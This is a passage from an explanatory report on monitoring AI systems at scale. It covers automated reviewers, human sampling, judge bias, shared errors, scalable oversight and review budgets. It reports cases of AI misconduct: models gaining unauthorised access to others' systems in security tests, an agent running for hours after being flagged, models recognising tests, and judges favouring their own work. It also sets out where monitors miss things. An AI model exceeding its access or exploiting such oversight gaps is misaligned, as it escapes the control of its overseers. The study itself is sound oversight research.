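| People at $40 an hour | $1.4 billion |

Even at ten times these prices, the large model would cost less than 3% of the human wage bill.

The department pays for a model's instructions and answers as well as for the letters it reads. A 300-token instruction, repeated with every letter, adds $60,000 to the small model's bill, although some companies charge less for repeated text. A one-word answer costs almost nothing, but if the large model wrote a 200-token explanation for every letter, the explanations would cost $5 million, more than the reading. The department can save most of that by asking for explanations only in the second layer.

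In the four-layer system, the small model costs about $200,000, the large model about $10,000, and the summaries less than $100. Even if people read all 10,810 remaining letters in full, the total is only about $225,000. The second layer is especially good value because it saves almost $1.4 million of human reading.

This total leaves out the cost of measuring what the system missed. Reading a random sample large enough to have a 95% chance of containing at least one of the 1,000 warnings would cost $4.2 million, almost 20 times as much as the whole review. People who quote a low price for machine reading usually leave out this cost.

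### Two scans of more than 100 million transcripts

After finding that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those, because people would have needed more than 150 person-years to read them at two minutes each. The scan found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

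An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the four incidents. The fourth was in transcripts that the scan didn't include, so even a perfect reviewer would have missed it. A filter's recall doesn't reflect such misses, because it is measured only on the items the filter is given.

Anthropic also scanned 133 million chats between contractors and its models for dangerous biological content. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of which Anthropic's own teams had produced. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) reports that people read the 62 flagged chats that did not come from deliberate safety testing and found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help.

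The 62 flags come to about nine per million chats. At the letter filter's false positive rate of 0.1%, there would have been 133,000. A person can read 62 short chats in an afternoon, so a strict filter makes human review easy. But it may also miss more harmful chats, and reviewing the 62 it flagged can't show how many it missed.

### Summaries of summaries

Flags help the department find particular letters, but its ten-page report has to describe the whole collection. The department could produce it by summarising the letters in stages. OpenAI tried this in 2021 with whole books. A version of GPT-3 summarised short sections of a book, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered everything. People could judge each step without reading the book, by comparing a summary with the short text it came from, and OpenAI used their judgments to train the model.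 The summaries matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of the books. Models have improved greatly since then, but a billion letters are far too many for a model to read at once.

Suppose a model reads ten pages at a time and writes one. The first round turns a billion pages into 100 million, the second turns those into 10 million, and after eight rounds ten pages are left. The rounds after the first add only 11% to the reading. Over all eight rounds the model writes 111 million pages, which costs about $74,000 with the small model and $1.9 million with the large one.

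The main danger is that a fact reaches the report only if all eight rounds keep it. If each round has a 90% chance of keeping an important warning, the warning has only a 43% chance of reaching the report. Raising that to 90% would require each round to keep it 98.7% of the time. A complaint that appears in millions of letters is much safer, because many summaries can omit it and it can still reach the report through others. Staged summaries are therefore better at describing common themes than at finding rare facts.

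Summarizing in rounds also makes counts unreliable. If one summary refers to "many" letters about a bridge and another to "several", the model in the next round can't add them up. It would be better to have the first round record whether each letter mentions the bridge, and have an ordinary program do the counting. Invented statements can also go undetected, because a model in a later round reads only the summaries and can't check whether a claim appeared in a letter.

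This design makes checking easier. A person can compare one summary with its ten source pages in about 23 minutes, so checking a random sample of 385 summaries, enough for a margin of error of five percentage points, takes about 150 hours. But nine-tenths of the summaries come from the first round, so a random sample would include few from the later rounds, where a mistake affects far more of the report. The department should therefore check extra summaries from the last few rounds.

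### Agreement among several models

In another design, several models judge the same case, and disagreement between them serves as a warning. Fang, Johnston and colleagues tested this on software that looks for bleeding in brain scans (*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, 2025). Hospitals usually buy such software from a vendor and can't see how it reaches its answers. The Stanford team trained five other models for the same task and ran them alongside the software on 2,919 brain-scan studies.

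The monitor works in four steps:

1. The main model reads a scan and reports a bleed or no bleed.
2. The five other models read the same scan separately.
3. The monitor calculates the share of the five that agree with the main model, from 0% to 100%.
4. The radiologist sees whether to place more, less or the usual confidence in the main model's answer, and may look again or ask a colleague.

A Stanford HAI policy brief on the work reports that these warnings improved accuracy whenever the main model had reported a bleed, however common bleeds were. When the model had reported no bleed, the warnings helped modestly if bleeds were fairly common, but the false alarms often outweighed the benefit if bleeds were rare.

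As an invented example, suppose 200 of 10,000 scans show a bleed. The main model finds 180 of them and wrongly reports bleeds in 490 scans that have none. The monitor flags as doubtful 60% of the main model's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones.

| Main model's answer | Useful warnings | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 294 | 9 |
| No bleed | 12 | 466 |

A radiologist who gets a warning about a reported bleed has good reason to look again. After a report of no bleed, there are 39 false alarms for each useful warning. If 2,000 of the scans showed a bleed and the error rates stayed the same, there would be about three false alarms for each useful warning. The brief recommends setting the warning threshold to suit each hospital and how common the disease is there.

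The monitor worked better with more models, and the brief recommends using four or five. Its mistakes were mostly on scans that are hard for radiologists too, such as those with very faint bleeds. All five models can agree on a wrong answer, and the monitor then makes the radiologist more confident in it. The monitor's performance also varied with patients' sex, age and race.

The monitor runs on every scan without waiting for anyone to establish the correct answer, which is often the most expensive part of monitoring. People still have to label scans to train the five models, and a monitor for another disease would need its own labels.

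### Scanning test records for flaws

Developers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, to measure what AI agents can do. A flaw in a benchmark can make an agent look better or worse than it is, and often the only sign of the flaw is in the transcripts of the agent's work. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) cites runs of 100 million to a billion tokens per task. One person would need more than two and a half years to read even 100 million tokens. A large model could read them for $500 at the prices assumed above.

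Mohl and colleagues had two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scan transcripts for four kinds of flaw: answers that the agent could look up, tasks it could pass by guessing, unclear answer formats, and broken tools. The models graded each transcript from 0 (no evidence of a flaw) to 3 (a flaw that affects the result), and transcripts graded 2 or higher were flagged. People then graded a selection of flagged and unflagged transcripts, and the team weighted the results to represent the whole set.

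The team also tried two ways of combining the models. One flagged a transcript if either model flagged it. The other averaged the two grades, rounded down, and flagged the transcript only if the result was at least 2. Each cell of the table shows recall, then the false positive rate.

| Flaw | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.6 | Either model | Averaged grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer available | 70%, 16% | 42%, 5% | 75%, 20% | 39%, 4% |
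| Guessable task | 93%, 14% | 44%, 6% | 93%, 17% | 52%, 4% |
| Unclear answer format | 25%, 3% | 45%, 11% | 61%, 13% | 15%, 2% |
| Broken tools | 74%, 11% | 17%, 8% | 78%, 17% | 10%, 3% |

Accepting a flag from either model helped most with unclear formats, where each model found flaws that the other missed. Averaging produced the fewest false flags but greatly reduced recall. For broken tools, the paper's figures imply that only about one in six of GPT-5.4's flags was correct.

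Many false flags arose because the models lacked information about a benchmark's purpose. In the CORE-Bench benchmark, setting up missing software is part of the task, but the scanners reported the missing software as a fault. They also flagged almost every transcript from a hacking benchmark for giving agents access to secret information, which the agents were supposed to obtain. Longer instructions might prevent some of these errors at low cost.

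The scanners still found flaws. Some CORE-Bench tasks require an agent to rerun a piece of research and report a detail of the resulting graph, such as the label of the orange line. The code that draws the graph contained the label, so an agent could answer without running anything. In another task, the benchmark accepted "blue" as the colour of a line but rejected "light blue". A scanner with low recall on single transcripts can still find a flawed benchmark if the flaw appears in many of them. With a recall of 40%, it has a better than 99% chance of flagging at least one of ten flawed transcripts, provided its misses are independent.

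Showing that a benchmark is sound takes more reading. Mohl and colleagues calculated how many transcripts have to pass without a single flaw before one can conclude that fewer than 5% are flawed. Their answers match the rule of three with an allowance for recall:

n = 3/(pr),

where p is the highest acceptable share of flawed transcripts and r is the reviewer's recall. For people with a recall of 80%, n is 75. For a scanner with a recall of 50%, it is 120. Since a scanner can read another 45 transcripts for very little, a weak but cheap reviewer can be the better choice for this purpose.

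The recall figures are uncertain. For GPT-5.4 and broken tools, the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 100%, because the team found few real examples. The people who graded the test transcripts could also see the scanners' output. This may have helped them notice flaws they would have missed, but it may also have made them agree with the scanners too readily, so the true error rates could be higher.

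### How little people now read

AI companies use automated reviewers to watch the agents that work inside them. Early in 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitor had covered tens of millions of records of coding agents over five months. IT Brief UK reports that about 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity and none reached the highest level. That puts the share sent on for human review between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI's own tests. The monitor had also flagged every case that employees reported separately. This is encouraging, though employees can report only the problems they notice.

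The share is even lower at Anthropic. According to Pistillo and colleagues, automated reviewers there flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged, so people read about one in every one to two million. That flag rate covers only the company's most-used internal platform, so the share could be different across all its agents' work.

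Reading one transcript in a million could be enough if the right ones reach people. But the automated layers have to discard about 2,000 flags for each one that a person reads. If one flag in 1,000 were serious, there would be 100 serious cases a week, twice the 50 flags that people read. Those 50 are not a random sample, so reviewers can't use them to estimate how often agents misbehave.

At their usual pace, people would never clear the backlog of 5,000 flags that Pistillo and colleagues imagine if the usual 50 new cases kept arriving each week. The time needed is

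weeks = 5,000/(c − 50),

where c is the number of transcripts that people can read in a week. Doubling the pace to 100 a week still leaves a wait of 100 weeks. To finish in four weeks, people would have to read 1,300 a week. At half an hour each, that is 650 hours of work a week, or about 16 full-time reviewers, whereas the usual 50 take less than one person's working week.

Delay matters because the agents may still be running. In one case OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the agent ran for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. With 5,000 flags at once, a company would probably do better to stop all the agents involved first, then group the flags by cause and read a few from each group. It could also clear the backlog by sending the flags through its usual automated layers, but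 at the normal rate of one in 2,000, only two or three would reach a person.

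## How far automated reviewers can be trusted

People at OpenAI and Anthropic read so few transcripts that software makes the final judgment on almost all of them. An old objection to any such arrangement is that the software makes mistakes too, and to find them all, people would have to check every verdict, which takes as long as checking the AI system's outputs themselves. According to this objection, an automated reviewer saves no work unless its owner trusts it blindly.

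The usual answer is that people only need to measure how often the reviewer is wrong. Suppose it approves 950,000 of a chatbot's million replies. At two minutes each, people would need almost 32,000 hours to read all the approved replies, but they could read a random 1,000 of them in about 33 hours and estimate what share were approved by mistake.

Checking a sample of an automated reviewer's decisions works if people can recognise its mistakes, if those mistakes are common enough to turn up in the sample, and if the reviewer performs as well in everyday use as it did when they measured it. Knowing the error rate must also be enough for the purpose, because a company that knows its reviewer misses 5% of dangerous replies will still send those replies to customers.

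### Measuring a reviewer's errors

The most direct way to test an automated reviewer is to compare its verdicts with expert labels. The rarer the errors, the more people have to read. Mohl and colleagues, who tested scanners for flawed benchmarks, calculate that a useful estimate of recall requires about 100 confirmed flaws. If 10% of transcripts contain a flaw, people have to read about 1,000 to find that many. If one chatbot reply in 1,000 is wrong, they have to read about 100,000 replies, which takes about 3,300 hours. Mohl and colleagues had people read extra transcripts that the scanners had flagged, and still found it hard to reach 100.

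Once people know the error rates, they can correct the reviewer's totals. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the formula

θ = (p + b − 1)/(a + b − 1),

where p is the share of replies the reviewer approves, a is the share of correct replies it approves, b is the share of wrong replies it rejects, and θ is the share of replies that are really correct. In their example, a is 90% and b is 70%. If this reviewer approves 84% of a chatbot's replies, 90% are really correct. A chatbot that is right only half the time would get a score of 60%. The uncorrected scores make the good chatbot look worse than it is and the bad one look better.

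The correction works well only when the reviewer is accurate. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which about 200 human labels give an interval less than ten points wide, but the corrected accuracy there is zero. For the chatbot that is right 90% of the time, their method gives a margin of more than seven points either way with 200 random labels. Using those labels alone, without the reviewer, would give a margin of about four points. If the reviewer judged 98% of correct replies and 98% of wrong replies correctly, the corrected margin would be between two and three points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that corrected scores become unstable when the reviewer is poor, and recommends publishing both of the reviewer's error rates alongside any score.

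A good enough reviewer may not exist for the newest models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a reviewer is no more accurate than the model it judges, using human labels to correct the reviewer's errors can't cut the number of labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, the savings were larger only when a leading model judged much weaker ones.

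Companies often report a simpler figure, the share of verdicts on which the reviewer and people agree. It can be very misleading. If one reply in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer that approves everything agrees with the experts 99.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common alternative, allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (A − E)/(1 − E),

where A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. The reviewer that approves everything gets a kappa of zero. Dorner and colleagues show that 85% agreement is compatible with overestimating or underestimating a model's accuracy by 15 points. Kappa has a limit of its own, because two raters who make the same mistakes will agree very well.

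### Seeded errors

A company can plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real items to see whether the reviewer catches them. This avoids the long search for rare mistakes. Airports have tested their baggage screeners this way for decades. Software adds the image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals the test. Clinical laboratories likewise analyse samples from an outside organisation that already knows what they contain.

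Suppose a company plants 100 wrong replies among its chatbot's real ones and the reviewer flags 80 of them. The reviewer's recall on seeded errors is 80%, give or take about eight points. Writing the 100 replies might take a few days, compared with the 3,300 hours needed to find 100 real mistakes. The company can also estimate how many real errors the reviewer missed. If its recall on real errors is also 80% and it has flagged 400 of them, there were about 500 in total, so it missed about 100.

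The weakness of testing a reviewer with seeded errors is the assumption that they are as hard to find as real ones. If the reviewer found 400 real errors and that was only half of them, it missed another 400, whatever share of the seeded errors it caught. Mohl and colleagues planted flaws while developing their scanners because real examples were scarce, but measured the finished scanners only on real transcripts.

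Recall measured on seeded errors will also be too high if reviewers do better when they suspect a test. Laboratory staff can often recognise a test sample by its packaging, and could run it twice or give it to their most careful technician. US rules therefore require laboratories to treat test samples like patients' samples.

Automated reviewers may catch planted errors more reliably than real ones. Some models have recognised that they were being tested, and a model can also respond to cues without recognising the test. People who plant errors by hand tend to put one clear mistake in an otherwise tidy reply, while real mistakes come with misspelled questions and missing context. A company can make its tests more realistic by reusing mistakes that customers reported, keeping them in their original conversations and sending them through the same software as everything else. If the reviewer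 catches 60% of these mistakes and 95% of the invented ones, the 60% figure is the better guide to how it handles real mistakes.

### Bias and wording

Using the same model to write and review replies is convenient but risky, because it may be more lenient with its own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 language models judge one another's work against criteria that a program could verify, such as whether a piece of code passes a test. They counted how often each judge passed work that had failed. On code, eight of the 12 wrongly passed their own work significantly more often than that of unrelated models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 78% more likely to make this error with its own work, and GPT-5 was 20 times as likely, although GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. On a test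 of following simple instructions, most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Earlier research often confused bias with merit. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model that always prefers its own answers to those of a much weaker one may simply be right. Pombal and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only work that failed. Even then, favouritism may not be the cause, since a model that misunderstood a task when writing code may misunderstand it again when checking the code. Either way, a company's reviewer is weakest on the mistakes its chatbot makes. A majority vote among five models from different developers reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

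Verdicts also depend on the wording of the instructions. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two instructions that asked for the same thing in different words. They also repeated each instruction unchanged so that they could subtract each judge's ordinary inconsistency. Rewording lowered agreement by 18 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, and by about six points when they said whether a statement was true. Much of the difference came from the scale, because the loss fell to about seven points when the researchers reduced the coherence ratings to "high" or "low". A company that wants stable measurements should therefore ask its reviewer yes-or-no questions where it can.

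Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five models judge the same material under five wordings of the instructions, and gave ten freelancers the same sets of instructions. Agreement, on a scale similar to Cohen's kappa, was 0.80 for the people and averaged 0.40 for the models, compared with 0.89 when the models received identical instructions each time. Rewording reduced agreement less on questions with concrete criteria, such as whether the evidence supports an answer, than on questions about quality. The scale gives lower figures than a simple percentage would, and some of the models were old by 2026, so Bellibatlu and colleagues' smaller effects are probably the better guide to current automated reviewers.

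Both studies imply that a measured error rate applies only to a model with the instructions it was tested with, so it no longer holds if someone rewrites them. The surrounding software matters too. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran one judge inside an agent program instead of calling it directly, it gave conflicting verdicts on identical requests more often. Asking for each verdict in several wordings makes the results more stable. Subasic and colleagues found a selective version that roughly doubles the computation, whereas using all five wordings every time multiplies it by five.

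### Errors that reviewers share

Adding another model as a second reviewer seems an obvious remedy, but its value depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of wrong items that both reviewers accept as

J = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 wrong replies. One reviewer accepts 10% of them and the other accepts 5%.

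| Correlation between errors | Wrong replies both reviewers accept |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 |
| 0.25 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 31 |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 50 |

The better reviewer alone would let 50 wrong replies through. Adding the other reviewer would stop 45 of those if the two reviewers' errors were independent, but only 29 if the errors had a correlation of 0.25.

Real correlations are in the middle of this range. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between the models' answers. They also tested the common advice to pair models from different developers, using simple classifiers that extract a verdict from each model's internal activity. With one method, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false claims that both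 models accepted fell only slightly, from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for different-family pairs. With another method, the share was slightly higher for different-family pairs. Choosing a more accurate second reviewer helped more than choosing one from a different family.

The same paper offers a way to detect some shared errors without human labels. Each reviewer judges a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. If both reviewers accept both statements, they have certainly made the same mistake. The test misses the error when both accept the false statement and reject the true one. Up to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false, and the test could prove only 11%.

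Larger panels don't solve the problem. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes them worth 2.2 independent judges. The task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Many of the questions had also divided the 100 people who labelled each one, so shared errors may be less common on clearer tasks.

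A panel of automated reviewers can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used language models to check product data for online shops. Its 21 combinations of model and instructions were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but the full panel outperformed each combination alone.

The correlation may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same for more accurate ones. Oversight by better models isn't necessarily worse overall. If each of two reviewers accepted only 1% of wrong replies, and their errors had a correlation of 0.6, about six of the 1,000 wrong replies would get past both, compared with 21 before. But the second reviewer would help less, because one alone would have stopped all but ten.

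### An automated meta-analysis

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments and normally takes researchers months of reading. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had AI agents do nearly all of this work for experiments on people working with generative AI. The agents searched 15,495 records, kept 2,403 after reading titles and abstracts, and included 420 after looking for and reading the full papers. They extracted 1,955 results from these. The system repeats the process on a schedule to include new papers.

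In what they call a sanity check, the researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each of the screening, full-review and extraction steps, but the paper doesn't report the results. They also had Claude Fable 5.1, which comes from a different developer than the GPT models used for the main agents, recheck 30 papers at each step. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-review decisions, and all the full-review disagreements involved papers whose text it couldn't get. It found no incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the extracted data.

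Even though the checking agent found no extraction errors in a sample of 30 papers, up to about 10% of the 420 papers, or 42, could still contain them, by the rule of three. If the agent notices only 70% of such errors, perhaps because it misreads the same tables as the first agent, the limit rises to about 14%, or 60 papers. The 90% agreement on screening is also imprecise, since 27 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 73% to 98%.

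Wrongly rejected papers are harder to find. The agents rejected about 13,000 records at the first step, and a random sample of 30 screening decisions would include about 25 rejections. Even if all 25 were correct, up to 11% of the rejections, or almost 1,500 papers, could be mistakes. If those papers passed full review at the same rate as the others, about 260 of them would belong in the analysis.

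A better audit would take a lot of work for a project of this size. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of the 420 papers contain extraction errors, people would have to check about 190 of them, almost half, and find no errors. Using a sample to measure a reviewer's error rate saves far more work when there are a million items than when there are a few hundred.

The main findings may still be sound, since they match those of the team's earlier meta-analysis, which covered older and almost entirely different experiments. Random extraction errors would largely cancel out in an average over 1,955 results, but errors in one direction would not, such as those that would arise if the agents often overlooked that a lower score was better. Findings that rest on a few experiments are more vulnerable to extraction errors. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that models from different families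 may make similar errors and call for larger independent audits.

### When people can't judge an item whole

All these measurements require someone who can tell whether a verdict is right. Perhaps nobody can do that just by reading a long proof, a large program or a report on a billion documents. Researchers in scalable oversight have proposed three kinds of help.

**Splitting the task** turns one large judgment into many small ones. In an early example, OpenAI summarised whole books by building up from summaries of short sections. Pombal and colleagues tested splitting the judgment itself. Their judges chose the better of two answers, gave one answer an overall score, or decided separately whether it met each item on a list. Judges still favoured their own work when they used the list, much less than when they chose between two answers but about as much as when they gave an overall score.

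Splitting work into pieces for review mainly helps when the work is long, because a person can check a random sample of the pieces and a company can share them among many people. It helps when the work is difficult only if an ordinary reader can judge each piece alone. Someone also has to check how the pieces fit together, since ten chapters of an argument can each seem correct alone and still contradict one another.

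In a **debate**, two models defend different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about short stories. Only the debaters could read the story, but they could quote from it to the judges, and software marked genuine quotations. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the answers. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

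The judges in this experiment lacked information rather than skill, so the experiment resembles the problem of the billion letters more than the problem of judging an expert. Suppose one model wrongly claims that no letter reports a death. If its opponent finds one that does, an official can settle the matter by reading that letter, which takes two minutes, whereas reading them all would take 17,500 person-years. If the opponent finds nothing, the official learns only that the search failed. Shared errors are also a danger here, because if both models misread the letter, the debate won't reveal the mistake.

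**Model-written critiques** point out possible faults in an output, which a person then checks. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues had contractors insert faults into code that ChatGPT had written, and trained a model to find them. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also reported faults that weren't there. Contractors working with it caught about as many faults as the model did alone, and reported fewer that weren't real.

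Critiques mostly make reviewing easier, since confirming a fault is usually easier than finding it. Bowman and colleagues saw a similar benefit when people questioned an unreliable assistant. Critiques reduce how much people have to read only if people trust the model enough to skip whatever it doesn't criticise, and then its recall matters as much as any other reviewer's. Critiques can also mislead, and may have misled the legal expert who changed 16 judgments after seeing a model's reasoning.

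### Reviewers need re-assessment too

An automated reviewer's error rates change even if the reviewer stays the same, because the system it reviews changes. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on older models' answers to maths problems and tested them on newer models' answers. Accuracy fell in all nine combinations of judge and training method, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining the judges on newer answers raised their accuracy by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so the fall was at least partly due to their outdated training, though newer answers may also be harder to judge. The judges were fairly small models trained only for judging, so a large general model that works from written instructions may be affected differently.

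A company should therefore measure its reviewer again after each significant update to the chatbot and each change to the reviewer's model or instructions. Suppose that happens 12 times a year, and each time people label 1,000 replies, spending two minutes on each. The work takes 400 hours a year and costs $16,000 at $40 an hour. That is about 1% of the cost of having people read a million replies, but it would add 16% to the $100,000 monitoring budget in the earlier chatbot example.

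Keeping a stock of seeded errors makes it cheaper to test the reviewer often, because running 100 old errors through an updated reviewer takes only machine time. The company has to keep adding new errors, or it will end up measuring how well the reviewer catches mistakes the chatbot no longer makes.

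## How to divide a limited review budget

Once a company has measured how often its chatbot is wrong and how many errors its reviewers catch, it can work out which replies are worth a person's time. A person should review a reply if

pdL > c,

where p is the chance that the reply is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, L is the loss that catching it avoids, and c is the cost of the review. Suppose a review costs $2, reviewers catch 70% of errors, and each error they catch saves $500. Review then pays when the chance of error is above 2/(0.7 × 500), or about 0.6%.

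In an earlier example, a filter picked out 10,000 of a million replies, and 8% of those were wrong. Reading one of the 10,000 costs $2 and avoids an average loss of $28. Of the other 990,000 replies, about one in 5,000 is wrong, so reading one avoids an average loss of only seven cents. The company should have people read all 10,000 and, apart from a random sample to check the filter, none of the rest.

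If a company has too few reviewers to read everything that passes this test, it should start with the items where review prevents the most loss per minute, which may not be the items most likely to be wrong. Suppose a reply about a $50 refund has an 8% chance of being wrong and takes two minutes to review. A reply about medication has a 1% chance of being wrong, takes ten minutes to review, and could cause a loss of $10,000. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, reviewing the refund reply prevents an average of $1.40 of loss per minute, and reviewing the medication reply prevents $7.

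Reviewers can also do harm by changing correct replies. If they spoil 1% of the correct replies they read, and each spoiled reply costs $500, the threshold rises from 0.6% to about 2%.

### Permanent harm and unknown risks

The threshold for review is much lower for harm that nobody can undo. If an agent might delete a customer's only copy of their records, and that would cost $50,000, review is worth its cost even when the chance of a mistake is one in 17,000. The review has to happen before the deletion.

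Averages can hide the danger of a single large loss. Suppose two agents each carry out 10,000 actions. One makes 100 mistakes that cost $500 each, and the other makes one mistake that costs $50,000. Both lose an average of $5 per action, but only the second could bankrupt a small firm. Chatrath and colleagues suggest adding a separate limit on severe losses, such as the average loss in the worst 0.1% of cases. That average is $500 for the first agent and $5,000 for the second. They warn that such estimates rest on very few cases. A company that refuses to put a price on a customer's death can instead set a maximum probability of death and pay for enough review to keep the risk below it.

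When the company doesn't know p, it should use the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities, rather than the most likely one. Suppose that after an update there is a 90% chance that the chatbot's error rate is still 0.1% and a 10% chance that it has risen to 10%. The average is about 1.1%, so review is worth its cost even though the most likely rate is far below the threshold. The review can be short. Reading 50 random replies costs $100 and gives reviewers a 97% chance of catching at least one error if the rate has risen, and a 3% chance if it hasn't.

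An AI system's own confidence is a poor estimate of its chance of being right. Chatrath and colleagues gave 16 agents audit questions about patient records. When the agents answered that a case was medically ambiguous, they were 80% confident on average but right only 34% of the time. Their confidence still helped somewhat in ranking cases, and a company needs only a ranking to decide what people read first.

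### Why partial automation can be cheaper

A company can also pay for a more accurate AI system, which leaves less work for people. Li and colleagues model this choice for tasks that depend on sight, such as reading X-rays or inspecting baggage. In simplified form, the total cost is

C = W(1 − δr) + K,

where W is what the task costs when people do all of it, δ is the share of the task that AI could do in principle, r is the share of that part that the AI takes over, and K is the cost of the AI. K consists of engineers' pay, training data, the computing needed for training, and the computing needed for use. Li and colleagues put the engineers at about $3.5 million over five years, a figure they adapted from the IBM forecasting system. They also assume that the firm collects fresh data and retrains the model six times a year, so a more accurate system costs more to maintain as well as to build.

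Each gain in accuracy takes more data and computation than the last. Li and colleagues trained an image model in 80 configurations and fitted a curve to the results. According to the curve, four times as much data and 100 times as much training computation would raise the share of work saved on a simple yes-or-no task from 80% to 91%.

Suppose people do a task for $1 million a year, and AI could in principle do all of it. A system that does 80% of the work costs $200,000 a year, and one that does all of it costs $600,000. With the cheaper system, the company also pays $200,000 in wages, for a total of $400,000. Leaving a fifth of the work to people saves $200,000 compared with automating it all. If there were five times as much work and the systems cost the same, the company would pay $1 million in wages with the cheaper system, for a total of $1.2 million, twice the cost of full automation.

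The model's results depend on scale in the same way. If each firm builds its own systems, automation is worthwhile for 10.8% of visual tasks, measured by pay (8.4% partial and 2.4% full). If one system could serve the whole economy, the total would be 99.6%, nearly all of it full automation. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best long-run outcome, but in their figures this holds mainly where firms can't share systems.

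The model probably understates how much work is left for people. In the model, their work shrinks in proportion to the uncertainty that the AI removes, but a radiologist may have to look at the whole scan to settle one last question. The model also leaves out how serious individual mistakes are, so a company still needs something like the rule above to decide which cases people should handle.

### Measuring reliability, review and cost together

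READY, the method that Chatrath and colleagues published in September 2026, starts from the reliability an organisation needs and looks for the cheapest amount of review that achieves it. In the test on patient records, it worked as follows:

1. An agent answers every question and states its confidence, and the researchers record whether it was right.
2. On half the cases, they find the confidence level below which answers should go to a person. They choose the one that requires the least review while meeting the target with five percentage points to spare.
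3. They apply that level to the other half, without adjusting it.
4. The agent qualifies only if the lower end of the 95% confidence range for reliability meets the target.

The reliability of the agent and its reviewers together is

R = ga + (1 − g)h,

where g is the share of answers that nobody reviews, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that people get right. The operating cost per case is the cost of running the agent plus (1 − g) times the cost of a review.

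Chatrath and colleagues set a target of 76% and assumed that people get 90% of the reviewed cases right. The table gives some of their results. Accuracy alone comes from the first half of the cases, and the other figures come from the second half.

| Agent | Accuracy alone | Cases people review | Reliability with review | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% |
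| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

GLM-5.2 needed the least review but was the only one of the 16 agents that didn't qualify, because its lower limit was below the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, and none separated its good answers from its bad ones well enough, so it qualified only because people reviewed everything. Sonnet 5 needed less review than GPT-5.4 because its confidence was a better guide to which answers were right. By the paper's figures, about 84% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's.

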